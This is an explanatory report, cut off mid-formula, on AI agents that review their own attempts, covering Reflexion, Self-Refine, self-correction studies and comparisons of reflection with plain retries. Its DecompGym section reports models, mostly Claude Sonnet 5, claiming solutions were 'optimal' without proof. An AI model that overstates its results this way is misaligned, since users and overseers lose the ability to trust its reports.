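# AI agents that reflect on their performance and learn new skills: how they work, how they are tested, and whether they are progress toward general intelligence

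## What it means for an AI agent to reflect and to learn

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in steps. It acts, receives the result, and acts again. Some agents also review their own attempts, write down what went wrong, and use those notes when a similar task comes up. Researchers call this reflection and learning. The methods range from a single instruction to check an answer before sending it, up to systems that retrain the model on its own past work, and nearly all build on the same few parts.

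### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed afterwards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a paper on where a model ends and the system around it begins, counts the weights as part of the model for this reason. It excludes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and any database the system searches. So an agent can change considerably from week to week while its model stays the same.

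Besides its fixed weights, a model has only the text in its context window to go on. The window holds everything the model can read at one time: its instructions, the request, and the record of its work so far. New text in the window can change what the model does, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown three dates in an unusual format will probably write the fourth the same way, but it will stop using that format if the examples are deleted.

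Long tasks reach the window's limit. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes the usual remedy, compaction. Once the history takes up a set share of the window, the surrounding software has the model summarize the earlier part and continues from that summary. In the report's version, this happens at 80 percent, and only the initial instructions and the ten most recent events are kept word for word. The model can no longer see details that the summary omits. The report also describes an alternative in which the model chooses which events to collapse into a summary, and an archive keeps the originals in case the model needs them again. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also warns developers of "context rot", in which a model recalls details less accurately as the text in its window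 grows, well before the window is full.

A model becomes an agent by running in a loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan toward goals, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) divide each turn of the loop into steps. The agent receives an observation, updates its memory, writes out some reasoning or a plan, and acts through a tool. The environment returns feedback, which goes into the next memory update. They stress that the observation is always partial. An agent working with a database sees the column names and the rows a query returns, and has to infer the rest.

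A model produces only text, so it needs a harness to run a query. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and retries. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "scaffold" as a synonym and lists some typical parts, including the code that routes the model's tool requests and the code that extracts its final answer. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. If an agent scores better after a week of use, the improvement could therefore come from either the model or the harness.

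The last part is the verifier, meaning anything that shows the agent whether an attempt succeeded. The Anthropic guide sorts these checks by who or what does the grading. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that does not match the expected pattern. A second model handles open-ended work better, but its verdict may vary between runs. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Any grader should usually check the state of the world, not the agent's account of it. In the guide's example, an agent ends its work with a message that the flight is booked, and the test is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An agent that took its own closing message as feedback could record a failed booking as a success. The agent must also receive the verdict to learn from it, so a score that only the testers see is not enough.

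### The learning loop

Suppose a company has an agent that answers employees' questions about sales, and a manager asks for the revenue in March.

1. The agent makes an attempt. It writes a query that adds up the "amount" column in the table of orders, and gets a revenue of $4,310,000.
2. Feedback arrives. A script compares the total with the accounting ledger, which has $43,100 for March, and returns a failure together with both figures.
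3. The model writes a reflection: the total is exactly 100 times too high, so the column probably holds cents and not dollars, and the query should divide by 100. The agent tries this and the figures match.
4. The harness stores a memory note, which is text saved in one session for use in a later one. It reads: "Amounts in the orders table are in cents. Divide by 100."
5. The next day someone else asks for the average order in April. The agent starts with an empty context window, so nothing of yesterday's work is in it. The harness searches the saved notes for anything about the orders table and loads the one it finds.
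6. The agent makes its next attempt, this time with the division already in the query.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the same process into one line of notation:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

The agent Π consists of its models, its context (which includes memory), its tools and the control flow that connects them. τ is the record of an attempt, and r is the feedback on it. The learning method f takes all three and returns a changed agent, Π′. In the database example, Π′ differs from Π by a single note. The notation also covers methods that retrain the model, which change the weights inside Π instead.

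The example is invented, but real agents work in a similar way. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI employees use to query the company's internal data. If an intermediate result looks wrong, for example because a faulty join between two tables has returned no rows, the agent looks for the cause and tries again. When a user corrects it or it finds something worth keeping, it offers to save the point to memory, either for that user or for everyone. In one case, the agent could not pick out the data for a particular experiment because the right filter depended on an exact string in the experiment's settings. A saved memory supplied it. As with the cents, the agent could not have worked this out from the column names alone.

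Each step of the loop can fail separately. The ledger might leave out refunds, which would make the feedback misleading. The reflection might wrongly blame duplicate rows. The note might be too vague to help ("take care with revenue"), or the next day's search might miss it. A successful retry is weak evidence that the reflection helped, since a model's output varies from run to run and a second attempt sometimes works by luck. Anthropic advises running several trials of each task because of this variation.

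### Reflection as a procedure

In this field, "reflection" means text in which a model judges its own attempt and says what to do differently. The word can also mean the step that produces this text. Unlike the reasoning a model writes before it acts, reflection responds to an attempt or draft that already exists.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that made the term common. One model attempts the task, and an evaluator, either a simple rule or another language model, scores the attempt. A further model then receives the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The harness adds this summary to memory and includes it in the context window for the next trial. The memory usually holds one to three summaries so that they fit in the window. The models' weights never change during this process.

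The hard part is working out which step caused the failure. A verdict of "fail" after thirty actions doesn't show whether the mistake was in the second or the twenty-ninth. The model's explanation is therefore a guess, and it can be wrong even if it is fluent. In the database example, the cause was easy to identify because few mistakes produce a result that is off by a factor of exactly 100, but most failures have less obvious causes.

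None of this assumes that the agent is aware of itself. Shinn and colleagues do call self-reflection an emergent property of language models and compare it to the way people learn from failure, but the loop would run the same way if a different model, or a person, wrote the summary. Gao and colleagues use even looser vocabulary. They write of an agent that identifies uncertain cases "through self-awareness", but the method flags inputs on which the model is unsure and gives it a little extra training on them. An agent's score on its second attempt does not show whether any AI system has self-awareness in the ordinary sense.

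### Three time scales

The shortest time scale is a single answer. The model drafts a query, rereads it, and adds a missing condition before submitting the result. The next is a series of retries at one task, where the agent reflects on feedback from a failed attempt and uses that reflection when it tries again. The longest spans different tasks, as when a note the agent wrote yesterday about March improves its answer today about April.

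Surveys often make only one distinction. Gao and colleagues separate learning during a task from learning between tasks, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) makes an equivalent distinction between methods that use more computation on one problem and methods that carry experience over to new problems. A two-way split groups self-correction with retrying, since both aim to solve the current problem. It is useful to separate them because a retry normally follows an external judgment of the last attempt, while a model that rereads its own draft may have no new information.

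Learning across tasks also has a different aim from learning within one. Within a task, any change that solves the current problem is good enough, even if it would be useless or harmful elsewhere. Between tasks, as Gao and colleagues point out, the goal is better expected performance over a range of problems, and the agent has time to compare many past attempts and look for patterns. An agent can be very good at recovering from its mistakes during a task and still carry no improvement over to the next one.

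### Where an agent can keep a lesson

A lesson in the context window takes effect immediately and needs no extra components. It lasts until the session ends or compaction removes it.

An external store, such as a text file, a database of memory notes or a skill library, lasts longer. A skill is a stored, reusable procedure made of instructions, code or both. For the sales agent, it might be a short script that checks the units of every money column before adding anything up. Changes to the agent's tools or harness code are also outside the model, but they can affect every task without a search for a relevant entry. Notes and written instructions, such as the lesson about cents, have an effect only when the harness loads them into the context window.

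Between tasks, some agents review old records in their stores and correct, merge or reorganise them, a process called consolidation. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post from LangChain, which sells software for building agents, Chase (2026) notes that the term for such a review in the agent OpenClaw is "dreaming". Anthropic uses the same word for its own version. Chase also classifies learning by whether it happens in the model, the harness or the context. By "context" he mostly means saved instructions and skills, so it corresponds to the external store in this report, not to the context window.

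The remaining place to store a lesson is the model's weights. Further training on past attempts could make a model divide by 100 for that table without a note. The model then has nothing to retrieve, and the lesson may blend with its other abilities. But the lesson is also much harder to inspect or undo. If the company switches the column to dollars, someone can correct a note in a few seconds, whereas changing a trained habit takes more training. Chase also warns that a model updated on new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. Avoiding this forgetting is a central problem of continual learning, which means learning over a long sequence of tasks while keeping what came earlier. Changes to the weights need not be permanent, though. The uncertainty method above restores the weights to their earlier values after each problem.

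There is some disagreement over whether an agent with fixed weights learns at all. Gao and colleagues take a broad view. They count a change to the weights, context, tools or structure as learning if it comes from the agent's own experience or feedback, aims at better future performance, and has a lasting effect on what the agent does. The note about cents passes that test, but following a user's one-off instruction does not. This broad view seems more useful, because the sales team cares whether April's figure is right, and because the same test can then be used to compare a notebook with a retrained model.

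### Memorization and generalization

A lasting change in an agent can still help it on only a narrow range of tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) distinguishes memorization from generalization. Memorization means that experience helps the agent do better on a task it has seen before, even with new inputs. Generalization means that experience also helps it do better on tasks it has never seen.

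Memorization in this sense includes applying a saved rule to new data within the same job. If the manager asks for April's revenue after March's, the agent can't reuse the old total and has to apply the rule about cents to new rows. The agent would be generalizing if it met an unfamiliar table of freight charges at another company and checked the units first because of what happened with the orders. The wording of the note affects whether it can do this. "Amounts in the orders table are in cents" can help only with that table, while "check the units of money columns before adding them up" could help almost anywhere, provided the agent acts on it.

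The border between the two depends on what counts as the same task, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The question about the average order in April uses a familiar table for a calculation the agent had not done before, so it could count as an old task or a new one. A tester has to decide which in advance. The tester also has to separate learning from ability the agent already had, usually by comparing the agent with a reset baseline, which is the same agent doing the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one.

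Two questions about these agents matter most. The first is how reliable the gains are, since a lesson can be wrong, go out of date, or be saved but never read. The second is what the gains show about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose competing definitions give different weight to learning. An agent that stops confusing cents with dollars has improved at its job, but people still disagree about whether many such improvements would add up to general intelligence or only to a long list of corrected mistakes.

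## Checking and revising an answer without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises an answer using only the question, its own draft and an instruction to review it. This is easy to add to an agent because it needs only further calls to the same model, but revising can make a good answer worse as well as improve a bad one.

### The draft, critique and revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known version of the loop. It uses one model and three prompts.

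1. The model receives the task and writes a draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it toward comments that pick out a particular passage and propose a particular change.
3. The model receives the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the feedback signals a stop or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

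In one example, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one at a time. The feedback points out that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next version uses.

The reported gains were large for 2023. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. The maths score barely changed, rising from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to poor feedback, because ChatGPT's feedback on maths problems was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

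### The 2023 challenge

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They noticed that several earlier studies, including Reflexion, had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. Under that rule accuracy can't fall, and on a multiple-choice test even random changes to the wrong answers would raise it.

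They ran the same kind of procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review as part of its input. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One revision without it | Two revisions without it |
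|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every revised score is lower than the first. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed because the wrong options often look relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model to switch answers. Other wordings of the request changed how much the score fell, but none raised it.

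Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, but the feedback prompt told the model to identify missing ones. In the original experiment, revision raised concept coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When the first prompt included the full instruction, the first draft reached 81.8 percent, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

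Revision also takes several calls to the model, which could be used in other ways. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of a model reached 83.0 percent accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent. A revision method should therefore beat voting that uses the same number of calls, but many studies don't make that comparison.

### When revision pays

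Suppose a model first answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly. Revision spoils a fraction *b* of the right answers, which leaves *a*(1 − *b*). It fixes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, which adds (1 − *a*)*f*. The new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the original accuracy *a* gives a change of (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, so revision improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*.

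A model that answers 100 questions with initial accuracy *a* = 0.80 gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If revision corrects a fraction *f* = 0.30 of the wrong answers, it fixes 6. The result then depends on *b*, the fraction of right answers that revision makes wrong. If *b* = 0.05, the model loses 4 right answers and accuracy rises to 0.82. If *b* = 0.10, it loses 8 and accuracy falls to 0.78. Accuracy stays the same when *b* = 0.075.

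The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that *f* must exceed *b* multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), a factor of 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 began with 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right and had 183 right after the first round of revision. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so fixing all nine could not have made up for spoiling ten. Reitich calculates that the revision spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, the narrowest range the published totals allow.

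Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 models with public weights fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, each fixed 35 percent of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1 percent of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4 percent. The larger model spoiled just 5.4 percent, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it had started near 89 percent.

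*f* also changes as *a* rises. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of a DeepSeek model's. A larger share of the DeepSeek model's errors came from how it set up the problem, and careful rereading is less likely to fix those.

An agent could revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang tried this with a small classifier that used signals from the first response, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while selective revision raised it to 86.0 percent. But on a test of causal inference, selective revision did not improve Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy, even though revising every answer would have raised it from 56.1 to 83.7 percent. Zhang treats the selection results as exploratory.

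### Why checking can be easier than producing

Both *f* and *b* depend on whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), for example, the goal is to assign true or false to each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment may take an enormous search, but checking one only means going through the formula clause by clause.

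Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on SAT and six other sets of tasks. On SAT, revision raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6 to 65.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. Revision changed at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong on SAT, compared with up to 13.25 percent on the reasoning benchmark BBEH. Among BBEH's subtasks, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although it was other language models that rated how easy each subtask was to check.

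Other tasks give the model nothing definite to check against. If someone asks whether a film review deserves a 6 or a 7, a second reading only produces another opinion. The sales agent's query from the earlier example falls in between. Because the model can see both the request and the query, rereading could show that the query covers April when the manager asked for March, but not that the amounts are in cents. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly concludes that prompting alone works mainly in unusually favorable tasks, such as those where the model can split an answer into parts and check each one.

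*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that revision amounts to answering again. A model's draft comes from the question and the model itself, so it contains no outside information about the right answer, and conditioning on it can't reduce uncertainty about that answer. In the paper's film-review test, all five main models moved further from the true ratings on the second pass, which fits this view or suggests that revising is worse than answering again. The prompt caused part of this loss by asking the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A neutral prompt reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

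But the argument leaves out computation. A draft adds no information to a SAT formula either, since the formula already determines which assignments work, yet revision helped a great deal. A model with limited time to think can gain from having a candidate to test. The argument is more convincing when testing the candidate means solving the whole problem again.

### Training a model to correct itself

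A model that can spot an error in a user's message may miss the same error in its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Across 14 models without special training for reasoning, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5 percent lower when the error was in the model's own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely a mistake followed by a correction. The effect is smaller for natural errors. When models were shown their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

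*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) first tested training on examples of corrections as a way to improve revision. Before this training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers on the MATH benchmark cut accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training on the model's own successful revisions, revision lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. After training on wrong answers paired with right ones, revision raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

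Imitation fails for two reasons. First, the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. The model gets better at fixing the old mistakes, but this improvement carries over poorly to the new ones. Second, a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best first answer and then leaving it unchanged. When the researchers added pairs in which a right answer stayed right, the second method scored 55.0 percent on both attempts.

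Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, a program grades them against known answers, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. This deals with the first problem because the mistakes always come from the current model. Ordinary reinforcement learning still had the second problem, so SCoRe has two stages.

In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its score by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful revisions. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, a second answer earns 3 points if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are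 wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

After this training, accuracy was 60.0 percent on the first attempt and 64.4 percent on the second. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revising originally lowered accuracy by 11.2 points and now raised it by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Revision spoiled a right answer on 1.4 percent of problems, down from 15.8 percent, and fixed a wrong one on 5.8 percent, up only slightly from 4.6 percent. Without the first stage of training, the gain from revising was 2.2 points, and without the bonus it was 2.6. The model received no feedback during the test, but its training depended on an answer key.

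### Models that check their work before answering

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning at length before answering. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models often recheck results as they work. Asking such a model to "check your answer" may therefore make it repeat a check it has already done.

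Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much those second looks improve accuracy. They went through the working of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and graded each possible answer the models reached along the way. More than 90 percent of the later reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first possible answer made up between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the total but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

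Training on such reflections still helped. Models trained on reasoning that continued to a sixth candidate answer scored about 4 points higher than models trained on reasoning that stopped at the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The method misses corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer, such as catching a sign error halfway through, so it probably understates how much reasoning models correct themselves.

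These models get mixed results when asked to revise an answer in a separate step. Tao and colleagues compared revising with answering again from scratch on a multiple-choice maths test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.4 percent when it revised and 95.7 when it started again. In a separate test, GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent after revising, while human annotators given the same instructions improved from 83 to 88. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, whose training had drawn on the R1 models.

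However, Stav and colleagues found small gains for Gemini 3 Pro outside SAT too, including a rise from 80.9 to 82.3 percent on open-ended BBEH questions. They did not compare revision with a second fresh answer or a vote, either of which might produce some of that gain without self-correction. Zhang found that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. The Phi result is hard to interpret because a length limit cut off about half of the model's first attempts before it finished its working.

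The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion comes from mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that has a model write, check and revise a proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without it, the same models had reported accuracies of 21 to 38 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of extra computation, but no answer key guided the process. Written proofs also suit this method because a checker can test whether each step follows. Later systems give the checker a larger role. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, which has a separately trained verifier, and Aletheia, which applies the same cycle of writing, checking and revising to research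 mathematics.

The 2023 result no longer holds as a general claim that language models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Its narrower finding has held up better. When checking an answer is about as hard as working it out, asking a capable model to reconsider its finished answer still helps little and sometimes does slight harm. This was true of GPT-5.2, though newer models may differ.

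In another experiment, Tao and colleagues told the models whether their first answer was right. All five main models then did better than when they revised unaided, largely because they stopped changing right answers. They had more trouble fixing wrong ones. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have fixed 33.3 percent of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3 percent, but Llama-3.1-405B fixed only 16.8 percent.

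## Trying again after a failure

When an agent fails a test, it learns that its attempt was wrong, which it could not have learned from rereading its draft. It can then start over, or first write a reflection on what caused the failure. Reflecting takes extra computation, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of success by more than another ordinary try would.

### The Reflexion algorithm

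Shinn and colleagues divide Reflexion into an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes the advice. One language model can fill all three roles with different prompts. The environment resets before each new trial, and the loop stops once the evaluator reports success. When the memory is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest.

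In one example, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. It finds both on desk 1, picks up the mug, leaves to look for a lamp, and fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and adds that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial it goes to desk 1, still takes the mug first, and switches on the lamp. The reflection was wrong to blame the order, but it helped because it included the lamp's location.

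### What Reflexion achieved in 2023

The three main tests used quite different feedback.

| Test | Task | Feedback | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 134 household tasks in a text simulation | A rule that flags repeated actions or more than 30 actions, or a language model's verdict | 22 points over 12 trials |
| HotPotQA | 100 questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | Right or wrong, from the answer key | 20 points |
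| HumanEval | Short Python functions | Up to six tests that the model writes itself | 11 points |

With the simple rule as its evaluator, the AlfWorld agent finished 130 of the 134 tasks. The baseline agent could also retry, but without reflecting, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotPotQA, the agents without reflection never solved a question they had failed the first time, which is surprising because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary. Adding a reflection to a record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points over the record alone. Reflexion therefore beat some form of retrying on two of the three tests, though Shinn and colleagues compared the agents by number of trials, not by computation. On the third test, HumanEval, the baseline was a single answer from GPT-4.

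A smaller experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust measured the effects of tests and reflection separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52 percent, or four fewer problems, because the agent couldn't tell when to stop and damaged working programs. With tests but no reflection, it still solved 60 percent. With both, it solved 68 percent, or four more problems than GPT-4 alone.

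Reflexion also failed to help on some tasks and with a weaker model. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 77.1 percent because the agent's self-written tests were unreliable. The agent stops as soon as a program passes its tests, but 16.3 percent of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. The weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26 percent on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

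### Comparing reflection with plain retries

Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of success on each try, and a perfect verifier. Four independent tries all fail with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the agent succeeds within four tries about 87 percent of the time without learning anything.

Now suppose that writing a reflection costs as much as making an attempt. Five units of computation then buy either five independent tries or one try followed by two rounds of reflecting and retrying. The five tries succeed 92 percent of the time. If each retry after a reflection succeeds with probability *q*, the two plans are equal when

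0.6(1 − *q*)² = 0.6⁵

which gives *q* = 0.64. Reflection has to raise the chance of success from 40 to 64 percent just to break even.

This arithmetic overstates the benefit of plain retrying when tasks differ in difficulty. An agent with an 80 percent chance on half its tasks and no chance on the rest also averages 40 percent, but it solves only about half of the tasks in four tries. More retries won't solve the rest, but a useful hint could.

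In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion on HumanEval with a 2024 version of GPT-4 and measured the cost. Reflexion solved 87.8 percent of the problems for $3.90. Calling the same model up to five times, stopping once its program passed the example tests, solved 92.0 percent for $2.51. A single call solved 89.6 percent. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Reflexion generated its own while the plain retries used those supplied with the problems. Scores on HumanEval were also close to the maximum by then, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks.

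There is some evidence that repairing a failed program can work better than writing a new one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing the same total number of new ones. On APPS, a set of harder problems, repair improved GPT-4's pass rate by up to 8 percent relative to new programs, but in other settings it made no difference or lowered the rate. Repair worked best when the model started with more programs and repaired each one fewer times. Ten different programs with one repair each did 5 percent better than 20 new programs, while two programs with ten repairs each did 3 percent worse than 22 new ones. This is probably because a larger set of starting programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and so easier to repair.

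Small models can do worse on a retry if they see the failed program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on an extended version of MBPP. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Parameters | Fresh attempt | Failed program and notice of failure | Failed program and test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
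| 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output, which included the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, gave no measurable advantage over telling the model only that its program was wrong. Reflection scored higher only with the largest model, by a margin that was not statistically significant, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models produce). With test output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

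The most recent comparison favors reflection. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on writing programs for 81 planning and scheduling problems. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits a large problem into parts that exchange results. A GPT-6 Astra judge checked the code for this method, and other checks covered running time, validity and solution quality.

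The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 cases. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of these, compared with 67 for one fresh attempt without reflection. With up to ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly helped agents succeed sooner. Across all retries, 66 percent succeeded with reflection and 39 percent without it. This gap somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reflection, because more of the retries without it were repeated attempts at the same hard cases.

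Reflection increased token use for nine of the eleven models whose token counts could be compared, though it could still save time. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, used 27 percent more tokens per problem with reflection but finished 11 percent sooner because it needed fewer attempts.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of reflecting, because agents that reflected also received their failed program and the judge's written explanation, while agents that started afresh did not. Much of the advantage also came from one rule, which forbade programs to label a solution "optimal" without proving it. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 92 of the 96 violations. When Cheng and colleagues counted the violations as successes, reflection's lead after one retry shrank from 27 cases to 8.

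Reflection therefore seems worthwhile when the feedback contains something the model would not have worked out by itself, such as a rule it has misread. Verma's small models got detailed feedback too but could not use it, so the model also has to be good enough to act on the feedback.

### Where reflection goes wrong

An agent may correctly judge that it failed but misidentify the cause. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of its bugs with those of human programmers, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent. Diagnosis is especially hard when a tool has returned false data in the correct format. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that nothing in the context then contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to restate it. In their tests on VitaBench, a set of long service tasks such as arranging deliveries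 and travel, Reflexion lowered the score of the model Qwen3-8B from 11.4 to 6.8 percent.

Advice can also be correct but too general to act on, as "take care with revenue" would be for the sales agent. DecompGym reports more success after specific feedback. When the judge had named a violation of the prescribed method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent knew only that its solution was not good enough, it succeeded in 25 of 64. The agent had much less information about what to fix in the second group, though those failures may also have been harder to fix.

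The third problem is that models repeat their failed attempts. In Verma's experiment, models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started afresh. Verma calls this anchoring. Written reflection reduced anchoring but didn't eliminate it. The penalty was largest for models whose first attempts were worst, and it also appeared in a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder.

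A model can also repeat a mistake when it starts afresh. On one DecompGym problem, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproven claim in all ten of its separate attempts. It couldn't see its other attempts, but it had the same misunderstanding each time, so the formula for independent tries doesn't apply to this error. Reflecting once on the judge's explanation was enough to fix it.

An overall success rate doesn't show how often a model repeats the same failure. *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a study of eight models on an open-ended task, therefore sorted second attempts into repeats of the original failure, new failures and valid answers. Average pass rates rose from 13–28 percent before reflection to 31–52 percent after it. Some of that increase could come simply from having another try.

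### Learning from attempts and scores in the context window

Reflexion turns a score into advice. A simpler method leaves out the advice and gives the model a list of its past attempts with their scores. Training has already fixed the model's weights θ, so any improvement has to come from the growing record:

*a*ₜ = π_θ(*a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁)

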